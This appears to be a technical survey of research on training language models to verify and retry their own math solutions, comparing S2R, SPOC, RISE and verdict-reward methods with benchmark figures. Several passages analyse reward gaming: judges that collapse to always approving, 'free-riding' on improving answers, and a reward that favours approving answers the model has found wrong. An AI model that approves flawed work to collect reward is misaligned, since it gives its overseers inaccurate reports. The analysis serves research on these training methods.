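Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 51.0% depends heavily on the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports 50.6% on MATH500 with greedy decoding and the model's chat template, the standard text placed around a question. It reports an average of 68.5% over 16 samples without the template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports 69.0% without a template. From a baseline of 69.0%, SFT gained about 13 points instead of 31.

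The difference is even larger on GSM8K. *S2R* reports 58.3% for the untrained model, but the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) reports 91.6% with worked examples in the prompt. After SFT the model scored 91.9%, so on this benchmark SFT may have taught it little more than how to respond to the prompt. The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning avoids this problem because both models had already learned the format.

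There is also evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the model correctly answered 45.5% of MATH500 problems when given only the first 60% of each question. Its MATH500 results may therefore overstate how well it solves new problems, and perhaps how well it checks them.

### Fixed and spoiled answers

Ma and colleagues also measured how often a wrong first answer became a correct final answer, and how often the reverse happened. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, only one set of whole numbers fits the published percentages, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

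| Training | First answer correct | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 408 | 6 of 92 (6.5%) | 8 of 408 (2.0%) | 406 |
| SFT, then process reward | 410 | 11 of 90 (12.2%) | 6 of 410 (1.5%) | 415 |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 412 | 12 of 88 (13.6%) | 4 of 412 (1.0%) | 420 |

Each total is two problems below the corresponding headline score, a small discrepancy that does not affect the pattern.

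After SFT, retrying made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Self-correction therefore did not cause the rise to 81.6%, even though the training traces were full of it. The model had become better at first attempts, or at least at presenting them in the expected format.

Reinforcement learning changed this. After outcome training, the model solved 14 more problems, 4 through better first answers and 10 through retrying. In those retries, it fixed 6 more wrong answers and changed 4 fewer correct answers to wrong ones. But in the two distilled models that *First Try Matters* examined, first answers accounted for at least 94% of the gain. An explicit verdict followed by a full retry may be easier to improve than a loose recheck in a long trace. The counts are small, though, and a few different answers would change the split.

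Most of the increase in corrected answers seems to come from better retries. Training with the outcome reward doubled the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed, but raised error recall over all solutions only from 66.8% after SFT to 70.1%. Even then, the model fixed fewer than one in seven wrong first answers, mainly because it often failed to find a correct solution after rejecting a wrong one.

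Process training raised verdict accuracy from 61.6% to 74.6%, compared with 66.5% for outcome training. Error recall fell slightly, to 64.8%, so the accuracy gain came from rejecting fewer correct solutions.

For Qwen2-7B, by contrast, outcome training barely changed the fix rate, from 20.0% to 19.6%, but reduced the share of spoiled answers from 8.4% to 3.9%. The process reward raised the fix rate to 22.2% and reduced the spoiled share to 5.4%.

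The models also learned to make more attempts on harder problems. After outcome training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 1.0 attempts on the easiest MATH500 problems and 2.1 on the hardest. Llama's average fell from 3.3 to 2.2 on the easiest level and rose from 4.1 to 5.3 on the hardest.

Outside mathematics, outcome training improved final answers but not error detection. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 90.8% while error recall fell from 75.2% to 72.2%. On FOLIO, a test of formal logic, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 61.6% while error recall fell from 32.4% to 29.0%. The model approved about seven in ten of its wrong solutions on FOLIO, so the error detection it had learned in mathematics transferred poorly.

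### The bias of re-solving

Language models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. Ma and colleagues wanted checks that test the answer in a different way, for example by substituting it back into the problem. When they asked GPT-4o for 100 checks, only 26 were of this kind, and explicitly telling it not to re-solve the problem raised the number only to 44. The GPT-4 version they used to write the training data reached 61, and they filtered out the rest.

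S2R compared the two kinds of checking by training separate models on each. The table shows how often the first verdict was right on MATH500.

| Model | Method | Correct first answers approved | Wrong first answers rejected | All verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Without re-solving | 82.8% | 68.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
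| Qwen2-7B | Without re-solving | 76.2% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without re-solving | 77.3% | 78.2% | 65.7% |

Checking a solution by solving the problem again makes a model more likely to approve it, whether it is right or wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that the previous solution influences the new one. The model may copy its earlier steps, or it may repeat its mistake, so that the two answers agree and the model approves a wrong solution. If the second solution were independent of the first, it would rarely produce the same wrong answer, and re-solving would catch most errors.

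The last column includes verdicts on later attempts. For each model trained to check without re-solving, that column's figure is lower than both figures for first verdicts, so later verdicts must have been much less accurate than first ones. Later attempts mostly occur on harder problems, where the model's checks are apparently least reliable.

The team used checking without re-solving in all the main experiments because its errors are more balanced, but this may not give the better final score. By the earlier retry arithmetic, if a retry is as good as a fresh sample, the gain is proportional to error recall minus the false-rejection rate. This difference is 0.48 with re-solving and 0.51 without it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 0.54 and 0.55 for Llama. For Qwen2-7B, re-solving is clearly better, at 0.58 compared with 0.46. When most retries of wrong answers fail, as they did after SFT, low false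 rejection matters even more, which also favours re-solving. Reinforcement learning might reduce re-solving's bias towards approval, but the team did not test it on models that check this way.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found the same trade-off in three other methods of self-verification, which it tested in a loop with repeated corrections. Each method shifted the balance between catching errors and preserving correct answers, but with all three, the models still spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

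### A similar loop on distilled models

Researchers at Meta built nearly the same loop, called SPOC, and tested it on larger models and two of DeepSeek's distilled models (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*). Each model first trains on its own solutions paired with its own short critiques, without a stronger teacher. Reinforcement learning then assigns a reward to each solution and each verdict. Most of their runs use RAFT, a simple method that samples several responses to each problem and fine-tunes the model on the best one.

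Zhao and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B model reached 61.0% on MATH500, compared with 55.0% for the best *S2R* version. The two were trained on different data. Zhao and colleagues also measured a higher score for the untrained model, 52.2% compared with 48.0% in *S2R*, so the gains of 8.8 and 7.0 points are closer than the final scores.

Most of the 8.8 points came from first attempts, which were correct 59.0% of the time. In its first check, the model rejected 135 of 205 wrong answers and 29 of 295 correct ones. It then wrote a second solution for all 29 of the rejected correct answers but only 79 of the wrong ones. These retries fixed 18 wrong answers and made 8 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2 points. As in *S2R*, detecting an error was much easier than correcting it.

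The 70B models hardly used the loop. The one based on Llama-3.1 approved 485 of its 500 first answers, including 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its verdicts were still 80% accurate, because 77% of its first answers were correct.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the verdict reward was necessary. When they rewarded only solutions, and only in responses whose last solution was correct, the Llama-3.1-8B model scored 59.8% on MATH500, compared with 61.0% under the full reward. It solved two fewer AMC problems and one more AIME problem. The full reward did slightly better overall, but chance could explain the difference.

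For the distilled students, the team also used a method they call RLOO, but it subtracts the full group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it is GRPO applied separately to each turn. The 8B student's MATH500 score rose from 62.6% to 87.2%, but the training may have done little more than adapt the student to an unfamiliar format. The starting score is low because the team used the original Llama chat format, which the student had not been trained on. With the student's own format, Zhao and colleagues measured 88.9% before this training, and DeepSeek reports 89.1%.

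The 70B student gives slightly better evidence. It scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 after training, compared with 65.9% for the untrained student in its own format. The difference is about three problems out of 30, from a single greedy run. On MATH500 the two scores were nearly the same (94.6% and 94.3%).

### Training the verdict before the retry

Solving, judging and retrying share the same parameters, so rewarding one can interfere with another. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, train the three skills in two stages. The models are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which again are not distilled reasoning models. Tags mark the initial answer, the critique and the revision. As in *S2R*, SFT excludes wrong initial answers from the loss, and the model learns to stop as soon as it judges an answer correct in its critique.

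The first stage uses GRPO to train initial answers and verdicts. A response gets 1 point for a correct initial answer, 1 point for a correct verdict and 0.1 for the right format. This stage does not train the revision, so a failed retry cannot affect what the model learns about solving or judging.

The second stage updates the whole response. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus a term that depends on what the revision achieved. Leaving out the format reward, the possible totals are:

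| Initial answer | What the model does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Approves it | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Revises it and succeeds | 0.9 |
| Correct | Revises it, still correct | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Approves it | 0 |
| Wrong | Revises it, still wrong | −0.3 |
| Correct | Revises it and spoils it | −0.5 |

This reward deals with several weaknesses of scoring only the last solution by favouring correct first attempts and discouraging pointless revisions. But it can also encourage the model to approve wrong answers. If the model detects that an answer is wrong and has a chance q of fixing it, revising gives an average reward of 0.9q − 0.3(1 − q), while approving gives 0. Revising gives the higher average reward only if q is above 25%. On hard problems, where retries usually fail, the second stage therefore discourages the model from rejecting answers it has identified as wrong, and it has no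 verdict reward to counter this.

After the first stage, verdict accuracy for the 7B model averaged 87.1% over the mathematics tests, up from 56.3% before training and 71.7% after SFT. The untrained model approved answers too readily, and on average only 40.9% of those it approved were correct. Training raised this share to 75.3%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that the model approved from 93.0% to 75.6%. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from catching many more errors. Han and colleagues do not report verdict quality after the second stage, where the incentive to approve wrong answers would show up.

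The team measured final accuracy on eight benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The baseline in the last column is the closest to a distilled student because the team trained each model on traces from Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, before applying GRPO.

| Model | Before training | Structured SFT | After first stage | After second stage | Qwen3 traces, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
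| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 48.0 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1 | 26.5 | 34.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 29.2 | 33.5 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

Here SFT lowered the scores of both Qwen models, whereas in *S2R* it produced most of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These Qwen models could already follow a chat format, so they had less to gain from examples of one. The full method beat the teacher-trace baseline by 0.8 to 1.3 points. It also produced shorter outputs, and on MATH500 the 3B model's were nearly 50% shorter than those of common baselines. For a distilled student that often rechecks needlessly, the shorter outputs could matter more than the small gain in accuracy.

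The evidence that separate stages prevent interference is weaker. Han and colleagues compared their method with a mixed version that trains everything together, and the staged version did better on all three models. But the mixed version rewarded only the final answer, not verdicts or revisions. The two versions therefore differ in their rewards as well as their order of training, and either could explain the result. A fairer test would use the same rewards in both versions and change only whether the model learns from them together or in sequence.

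## Rewarding the verdict in a distilled 1.5B model

In the S2R loop, the model writes and judges a solution in the same response. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated the two tasks in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*. They used GRPO to train DeepSeek's 1.5B student to solve problems and, in a second prompt, to judge finished solutions. For comparison, they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not a distilled reasoning model. The 1.5B student solved more problems than when trained on answers alone, but on hard problems its verdicts were right about as often as if it had rejected every solution.

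### Solving and judging in one training run

Each training batch contains both problems to solve and recent solutions by the model to check. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. These receive the usual answer reward and then go into a buffer. For each solution drawn from the buffer, the model writes eight checks, each ending in "Yes" or "No". In the simplest version, a check receives a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training on both kinds of prompt updates the same parameters.

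The buffer discards solutions after 60 training steps because the team wanted the judge to practise on mistakes the model still makes. For the 1.5B student, the buffer holds up to 40,000 solutions.

Zhang and colleagues delete the student's long reasoning to shorten the prompt, so the judge sees only the short write-up that follows it. The judge can still reason at length before its verdict, but checks averaged only 35% as many tokens as solutions for the student and 24% for the 7B model.

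In one of the student's published checks, the solution gives a probability of 0.82. The check writes out the same formula three times, includes one question about why two of its terms are zero, gets 0.82 again and approves the solution. The 7B model's published check also repeats the original calculation. Both solutions were right, so approval was the correct verdict. But S2R found that re-solving a problem makes a model more likely to approve wrong solutions too, and the verdict reward doesn't discourage re-solving.

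The distilled 1.5B model trained for 2,000 steps on the problems collected for DeepScaleR, with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per response. A fixed entropy bonus made its training extremely unstable, so the team used Skywork's adjustable bonus instead. The 7B model trained on the harder levels of the MATH training set, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. It lost half a point of reward for writing program code and another half point for giving a verdict without reasoning.

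### When most solutions are right

Zhang and colleagues report that the simple verdict reward was ineffective. As the model improved, right solutions came to dominate the buffer, and a judge could then earn a high reward without finding any errors. In the notation of the retry arithmetic, where p is the share of right solutions, a the false-rejection rate and r the error recall, the average reward is

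p(1 − a) + (1 − p)·r

Suppose six of eight solutions are right. A judge that always approves earns an average reward of 0.75. A judge that approves 80% of the right solutions and rejects half of the wrong ones earns only 0.725, although its verdicts are informative. This incentive can lead to always-yes collapse, in which the model approves every solution.

Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, saw a temporary version of this in Qwen2.5 base models, which were not distilled. Early in training, the models approved nearly all their own answers, and their verdict reward rose only because those answers were improving. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once answers improved more slowly, the models began to identify their own errors and the verdict reward rose again. Free-riding probably earned less reward there than it would for a strong distilled student, because the 1.5B model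 solved only 57% of MATH500 problems even after training.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the simple reward with one that depends on the problem's difficulty. They define it using the numbers of correct and incorrect responses "in the group", which probably means the eight solutions to the original problem. That would fit their description of the reward as higher for approving a right solution to a hard problem and for rejecting a wrong solution to an easy one. If so, the reward for a correct "yes" is twice the fraction of the eight solutions that are wrong, and the reward for a correct "no" is twice the fraction that are right. An incorrect verdict still earns 0.

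When six of eight solutions are right, a correct "yes" earns a reward of 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 and a correct "no" earns 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. The table compares the average rewards of four judges.

| Judge | Simple reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Always "no" | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Approves 80% of right solutions, rejects 50% of wrong ones | 0.725 | 0.488 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.75 |

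The informative judge now earns more than either constant one. In general, the average weighted reward is

p · 2(1 − p) · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · 2p · r = 2p(1 − p)(1 + r − a)

For a given problem, the judge can increase this only by increasing r − a, the gap between how often it rejects wrong solutions and how often it rejects right ones. Any judge that ignores the solution has r = a and earns 2p(1 − p), whether it always approves, always rejects or tosses a coin. When a retry is as good as a fresh sample, the same gap determines whether retrying helps, so it is a sensible training target.

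The factor 2p(1 − p) is largest when half the solutions are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong. The paper says the expected reward for a correct verdict stays at 1. This is true of the unweighted average of the two rewards, 0.5 and 1.5, but a perfect judge would earn 0.5 three times as often as 1.5.

### How GRPO cancels the weights

GRPO removes most of this weighting when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. All eight verdicts in a training group are about the same solution, so the correct ones all get the same reward. Suppose five of the eight are correct. If a correct verdict gets 1.5 and an incorrect one gets 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.94 and a standard deviation of 0.73, so each correct verdict has an advantage of +0.77. If a correct verdict gets 0.5 instead, both the mean and standard deviation are a third as large, and the advantage is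 still +0.77.

RLOO would keep the weights because it does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages would be +0.64 for a wrong solution and +0.21 for a right one, so the wrong solution would have three times as much influence on the judge.

If the team's code follows the published formulas, the weights matter only when they are zero. A weight is zero when the model solved the problem in all eight attempts or in none, and a correct verdict then earns nothing. The weighted reward therefore filters the easiest and hardest problems out of the judge's training. This can help with the imbalance between right and wrong solutions. If a model solves half of its problems in all eight attempts and the other half in four of eight, three quarters of its solutions are right, but only half are right once the problems it always solves are removed.

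The ablations in the paper's appendix are consistent with a modest benefit from the weighted reward. It gave the 7B model higher verdict accuracy than the simple reward throughout training, but the gain was smaller for the 1.5B student. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to use a fine-grained signal, but under GRPO the weighted reward is hardly more fine-grained than the simple one. Changing how long the buffer keeps solutions had little effect on accuracy overall, though keeping them longer lowered accuracy late in training, and keeping them for only 20 steps made training less stable.

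Other groups have corrected the imbalance in the loss, where GRPO's division cannot cancel the correction. *LaSeR* (2025) counts the right and wrong solutions in each batch and reweights the loss so that neither class dominates. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) repeats examples from the smaller class until both classes are the same size. It trains the verdict by SFT on the word "Yes" or "No", with no written check, alongside reinforcement learning on the answers.

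Sareen and colleagues also found a difference between GRPO and a clipped leave-one-out policy gradient in experiments with short traces on models that were not distilled. As they gave the verdict loss more weight, verdict accuracy on a balanced set rose from about 50% to 80% with either method. Solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35% with GRPO, while with the leave-one-out method it peaked at an intermediate weight and then declined slightly. They did not isolate the cause, but the difference is larger than most direct comparisons of RLOO and GRPO have found.

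### Solving with and without the verdict reward

The table shows the 1.5B student's results. The last two columns use 16 solutions per problem from the jointly trained model.

| Benchmark | Student | Answer reward only | Answer and verdict rewards | Majority vote of 16 | Verdict-weighted vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.3 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
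| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| AMC | 64.3 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.9 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 47.6 | 51.0 |

Adding the verdict reward raised average accuracy by 3.7 points over the answer reward alone. Accuracy did not change on MATH500 and rose by 3.6 to 5.3 points on the other benchmarks. For the 7B model, the average gain was only 0.7 points, and accuracy on AMC fell. The jointly trained student also beat DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 in the same tests.

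The 5.3-point gain on AIME 2024 equals 1.6 problems out of 30, averaged over ten samples per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation between single runs of 4.8 points for the student and 6.6 for DeepScaleR on this benchmark. With that much variation, two averages of ten runs would typically differ by two to three points by chance. The gain is about twice that, and similar gains on three other benchmarks make it more credible. Differences between training runs could add more noise, which repeated sampling from one trained model does not measure.

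The gains over the original student are harder to interpret because its scores here are low. On OlympiadBench, the student scored 32.9% in these tests and the jointly trained model scored 44.3%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 52.4% for the original student. They allowed about 32,000 tokens per response, more than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues did. Some of the improvement after training may therefore come from more responses finishing within the token limit, as in Skywork's runs.

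### Voting with verdicts

At test time, the model does not act on its verdict by trying again. It writes 16 independent solutions and one check of each, and a program chooses among the answers. The check yields a score s, the probability that the model gives to "Yes" after writing out its reasoning. The program then adds up, for each distinct answer,

the sum of (1 + α · s) over the solutions that give this answer

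and returns the answer with the highest total. With α = 0 this is a plain majority vote. With a very large α, the verdict scores decide almost everything.

On AIME 2024, the weighted vote reached 57.7%, compared with 52.0% for the majority vote. Methods that relied on an external 8B scoring model did worse than either. Picking the solution with the highest external score, for example, gave 46.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that external scorers work poorly on solutions from a model that has changed during training. The scorer's ratings correlated with correctness at 0.42 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 0.37 for their own trained 7B model, a small drop that fits their argument.

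The weighted vote's lead is weaker evidence of the student's judgment than it appears. The team set α to 0.1 for the student because its verdicts were less accurate than the 7B model's. With 16 solutions, verdicts with so little weight can only break ties. An answer with eight votes scores at least 8, while an answer with seven scores at most 7.7, and a one-vote lead is even safer when both answers have fewer votes. In a two-way tie, a random choice is right half the time if one of the answers is correct. Even perfect verdicts would therefore add 5.7 points only if such ties occurred in more than 11% of cases, and the student's verdicts were far from perfect. Ties between more than two answers leave more room for improvement and may be common on AIME, where a small model's answers vary widely. Some of the gain could also come from the two methods using different samples.

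The team's test of α on MATH500 suggests variation of that kind. The student scored 92.6% with α = 0.03, 93.6% with 0.1, 92.4% with 0.3 and 91.0% with 1. At both 0.03 and 0.1, verdicts can only break ties, and they break them the same way, so the same samples and verdicts would have given identical scores. The five-problem difference between those two scores must come from something else. The best value of α is therefore uncertain, but the drop at α = 1 is larger and leaves the student with the same accuracy as a plain majority vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the student's limited ability to judge.

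The 7B model was less sensitive to α, scoring between 86.6% and 87.2% for values from 0.3 to 5. Its weighted vote used α = 1, which lets verdicts overturn a clear majority. This beat the majority vote by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 3 points on AIME 2024 but was 2.7 points worse on AIME 2025.

The weighted vote also uses more computation than its baseline. If a check uses 35% as many tokens as a solution, 16 solutions with checks use about as many tokens as 21 or 22 without them. A fair baseline would be a majority vote over 21 or 22 solutions. Adding votes beyond 16 usually helps little, so this correction would probably be small.

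### Verdicts compared with constant answers

Zhang and colleagues report large improvements in judging and say their models can surpass GPT-4o at checking their own solutions. The student's verdict accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.0% to 56.7%. But if 43% of its solutions are right, as its solving score suggests, always answering "no" would be correct 57% of the time.

The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are approved. F1 gives no credit for rejecting a wrong solution, so always answering "no" scores 0. We can use accuracy and F1 together to estimate counts for 300 solutions, ten for each problem. These counts imply that at least 44% of the solutions were correct, slightly more than the solving score suggests. The first two rows of the table assume 44%.

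| Judge | Accuracy | F1 | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 56 | 0 | 0 | 168 |
| Always "yes" | 44 | 61 | 132 | 0 |
| 1.5B student before training | 38.0 | 49.5 | 91 | 23 |
| 1.5B student after joint training | 56.7 | 67.7 | about 136 | about 34 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 46.0 | 59.5 | 119 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 65.5 | 116 | 62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.3 | 71.2 | 132 | 61 |

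The trained student can tell right solutions from wrong ones to some extent, since no constant judge matches it on both accuracy and F1 score. Its accuracy is about the same as that of always answering "no", and its F1 score is well above that of always answering "yes". But it approves most wrong solutions as well as nearly every right one, with an error recall of only about 20% to 25%. Its F1 score is higher than GPT-4o's because it approves more right solutions, although GPT-4o catches nearly twice as many errors and is more accurate.

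The starting accuracy of 38.0% is also odd, because always approving or always rejecting would have scored higher. Before training, the student rejected about 14% of wrong solutions and failed to approve at least 31% of right ones. The most likely explanation is that some of its checks ended without a readable verdict and counted as errors. In that case, part of the 18.7-point improvement came from learning to give a readable verdict.

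The 7B model's results on MATH500 follow the same pattern. It solved 418 of the 500 problems, so always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 83.6% and an F1 score of 91.1%. The trained model reached 87.2% and 92.8%. It approved 414 of the 418 right solutions but rejected only 22 of the 82 wrong ones, an error recall of 27%. This is the only comparison in which a trained model beat GPT-4o on accuracy. GPT-4o scored 85.2%, rejecting 24 wrong solutions but also 16 right ones, compared with the 7B model's four. Before training, the 7B model's accuracy was 73.2%, so it too started below the accuracy of always answering "yes".

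High verdict accuracy can be just as misleading when nearly all solutions are wrong. The 1.5B model that Pan and colleagues trained had a verdict accuracy of 91.7% on AIME 2024, where it solved only 4.6% of problems. Rejecting every solution would have scored 95.4%. On MATH500, the same model scored 81.0%, far above the 57% that a constant verdict would have scored, so it could tell right solutions from wrong ones there. Sareen and colleagues avoid the problem by testing verdicts on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that any constant verdict scores 50%.

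### Choosing among samples and retrying

Verdict-weighted voting can use a much less accurate judge than a retry loop can. The judge only has to score right solutions somewhat higher than wrong ones, and if it approves everything, the result is the same as a majority vote. A retry loop stops as soon as the judge approves a solution, even a wrong one. The trained student approves at least three quarters of its errors on AIME, so most of its wrong solutions would never get a second attempt.

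The gap between the student's error recall and its false-rejection rate on AIME 2024 is about 0.1 to 0.2. By the earlier retry arithmetic, a single retry would raise accuracy by roughly one or two points if it were as good as a fresh sample and the student had a 20% chance of solving a problem it first got wrong. A majority vote over 16 samples raised accuracy by nine points, though it used much more compute.

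Zhang and colleagues leave repeated rounds of solving and checking to future work. Sareen and colleagues came closer to a retry with the same 1.5B student. They sampled solutions with a limit of 1,024 tokens and accepted the winning answer only if the model's confidence in it passed a threshold. Otherwise they sampled again with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and then 4,096. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily as they raised the threshold and more problems went to the longer limits. Each new attempt starts from the problem alone, so the student never has to find or repair mistakes in its previous solution.

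## Does learning to check improve solving: RISE and Learning to Self-Verify

Adding a verdict reward raised the distilled 1.5B student's solving accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. If learning to judge solutions also teaches a model to write better ones, a verdict reward is useful even for a model that never retries. The main tests of this idea used Qwen2.5 models that were not distilled reasoning models. In all of these tests, a verdict reward raised verdict accuracy, but the results differ on whether it improves solving.

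### Superficial self-reflection

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "superficial self-reflection" for rechecks that do not lead to a better solution. They sampled solutions from base models before any reinforcement learning and found that most of the models wrote phrases such as "let's try again". Some rechecks by Qwen2.5-Math-7B confirmed a right answer or fixed a wrong one. Others changed a right answer to a wrong one, or kept repeating without reaching an answer. In a smaller model of the same family, most of these phrases appeared in responses that ended with a wrong answer. A model may recheck more often on problems it is less likely to solve, so this does not prove that the rechecks were useless.

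Reinforcement learning does not reliably remove harmful rechecking. While training a 32B Qwen2.5 base model with answer-based rewards, Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, often saw the model reach a correct result, recheck it needlessly and then change it. The team calls this an "Oops Moment".

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for a model's failure to find flaws in its own reasoning. In one example, a 7B model trained only on answer rewards looks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. It proposes 222, writes "Let's verify", and confirms that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. It never checks divisibility by 5, so it approves a wrong answer. The paper's method, RISE, is meant to prevent this by rewarding correct verdicts as well as correct answers.

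### RISE: solving and judging in one step

At each RISE training step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. A program then puts 128 of these solutions into new prompts, and the model writes eight checks of each. One PPO update uses both the solutions and the checks. A solution scores 1 if it is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it has no boxed answer. Each check must end by predicting its solution's score exactly.

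The team trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems, and trained a second copy of each with the same settings but no training on checking. The table shows averages over MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC, OlympiadBench and Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems. The last column shows the share of the RISE model's solutions that are wrong, which is roughly the accuracy a judge would get by rejecting every solution.

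| Size | Solving: answer reward only | Solving: RISE | Verdicts: answer reward only | Verdicts: RISE | Always rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Verdict accuracy rose by up to 2.8 times, with the largest increase at 1.5B, mainly because the answer-only models were poor judges. At every size, their verdict accuracy is only three to five points above their solving accuracy, as expected of a model that approves nearly everything. Most solutions to these benchmarks are wrong, so simply rejecting more of them raises verdict accuracy a lot. The answer-only models also had no practice with the three-way score, and a rejection with the wrong negative score counted as an error.

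The 1.5B RISE model's verdicts are, on average, slightly less accurate than rejecting every solution. But it can tell right from wrong solutions on MATH500, where it solves 54.6% of problems and its verdicts are right 75.9% of the time. The 3B and 7B models' verdicts are 9 to 17 points more accurate on MATH500 and AMC than always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is better. They match or slightly beat that baseline on OlympiadBench and fall 6 to 18 points short of it on AIME and Minerva.

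The gains in solving are much smaller, and nearly all of them come from AMC, which has only 40 problems. On the three larger tests, average accuracy changed by −0.2 points at 1.5B, −0.4 at 3B and +0.2 at 7B. RISE therefore provides little evidence that learning to check improves solving.

RISE also looks for better checking inside ordinary solutions. At 7B, the share of responses containing words such as "verify" or "recheck" rose from 5.5% for the answer-only model to 6.5% for the RISE model, and average accuracy on those responses rose from 26.7% to 33.2%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain also comes from AMC, where the percentages correspond to 2 correct responses out of 23 for the answer-only model and 10 out of 26 for the RISE model.

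Using verdicts to weight a majority vote over four samples raised accuracy by 0.2 points at 3B and 1.9 points at 7B. The program multiplies the number of votes for each answer by a smoothed average of that answer's verdicts. As in the distilled student's weighted vote, the verdicts can only break ties. The four checks also add computation to the plain vote.

### Judging the model's current solutions

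Liu, Liang and colleagues tested whether the model needs to judge its own current solutions during training. In a second version of RISE, it instead judged a fixed set of solutions, all taken from the final answer-only model before training began. The amount of verdict data and the batch size stayed the same. Solving accuracy was about as good as in the first version, but verdict accuracy was much lower.

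A likely reason is that the model's errors change during training, so a fixed collection no longer matches them. Zhang and colleagues discarded old solutions from their buffer for the same reason.

When the team raised the number of checks from 12.5% to 100% of the number of solutions, verdict accuracy kept improving, but solving accuracy rose, dipped slightly and rose again. If learning to check were a strong cause of better solving, more checking should have produced a steadier gain in solving accuracy.

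Liu, Liang and colleagues later added experiments with Qwen3 models, trained on 10,000 problems from the DeepMath collection. In their conference presentation, they report that the models again improved more at judging solutions than at solving problems. Alibaba distilled the smaller chat versions of Qwen3 from larger models but did not distill the base versions, so these runs are evidence about distilled models only if the team started from the chat versions.

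### Training a model only to check

RISE rewards solving and checking at once, so its results cannot show what a model learns from checking alone. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the two skills separately. It used ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-Instruct at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and trained two copies of each with GRPO for 1,000 steps. One copy was rewarded only for correct answers, and the other only for correct verdicts on solutions.

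The second copy still writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems per step, but only as material for checking. A program discards malformed solutions and every problem that the model failed all eight times. It then selects 128 solutions, half right and half wrong, from a variety of problems. This balance removes the incentive for the model to collapse into always answering yes.

The table shows average accuracy and response length when the models solve problems from six benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

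| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Trained to solve: tokens | Trained to check: accuracy | Trained to check: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

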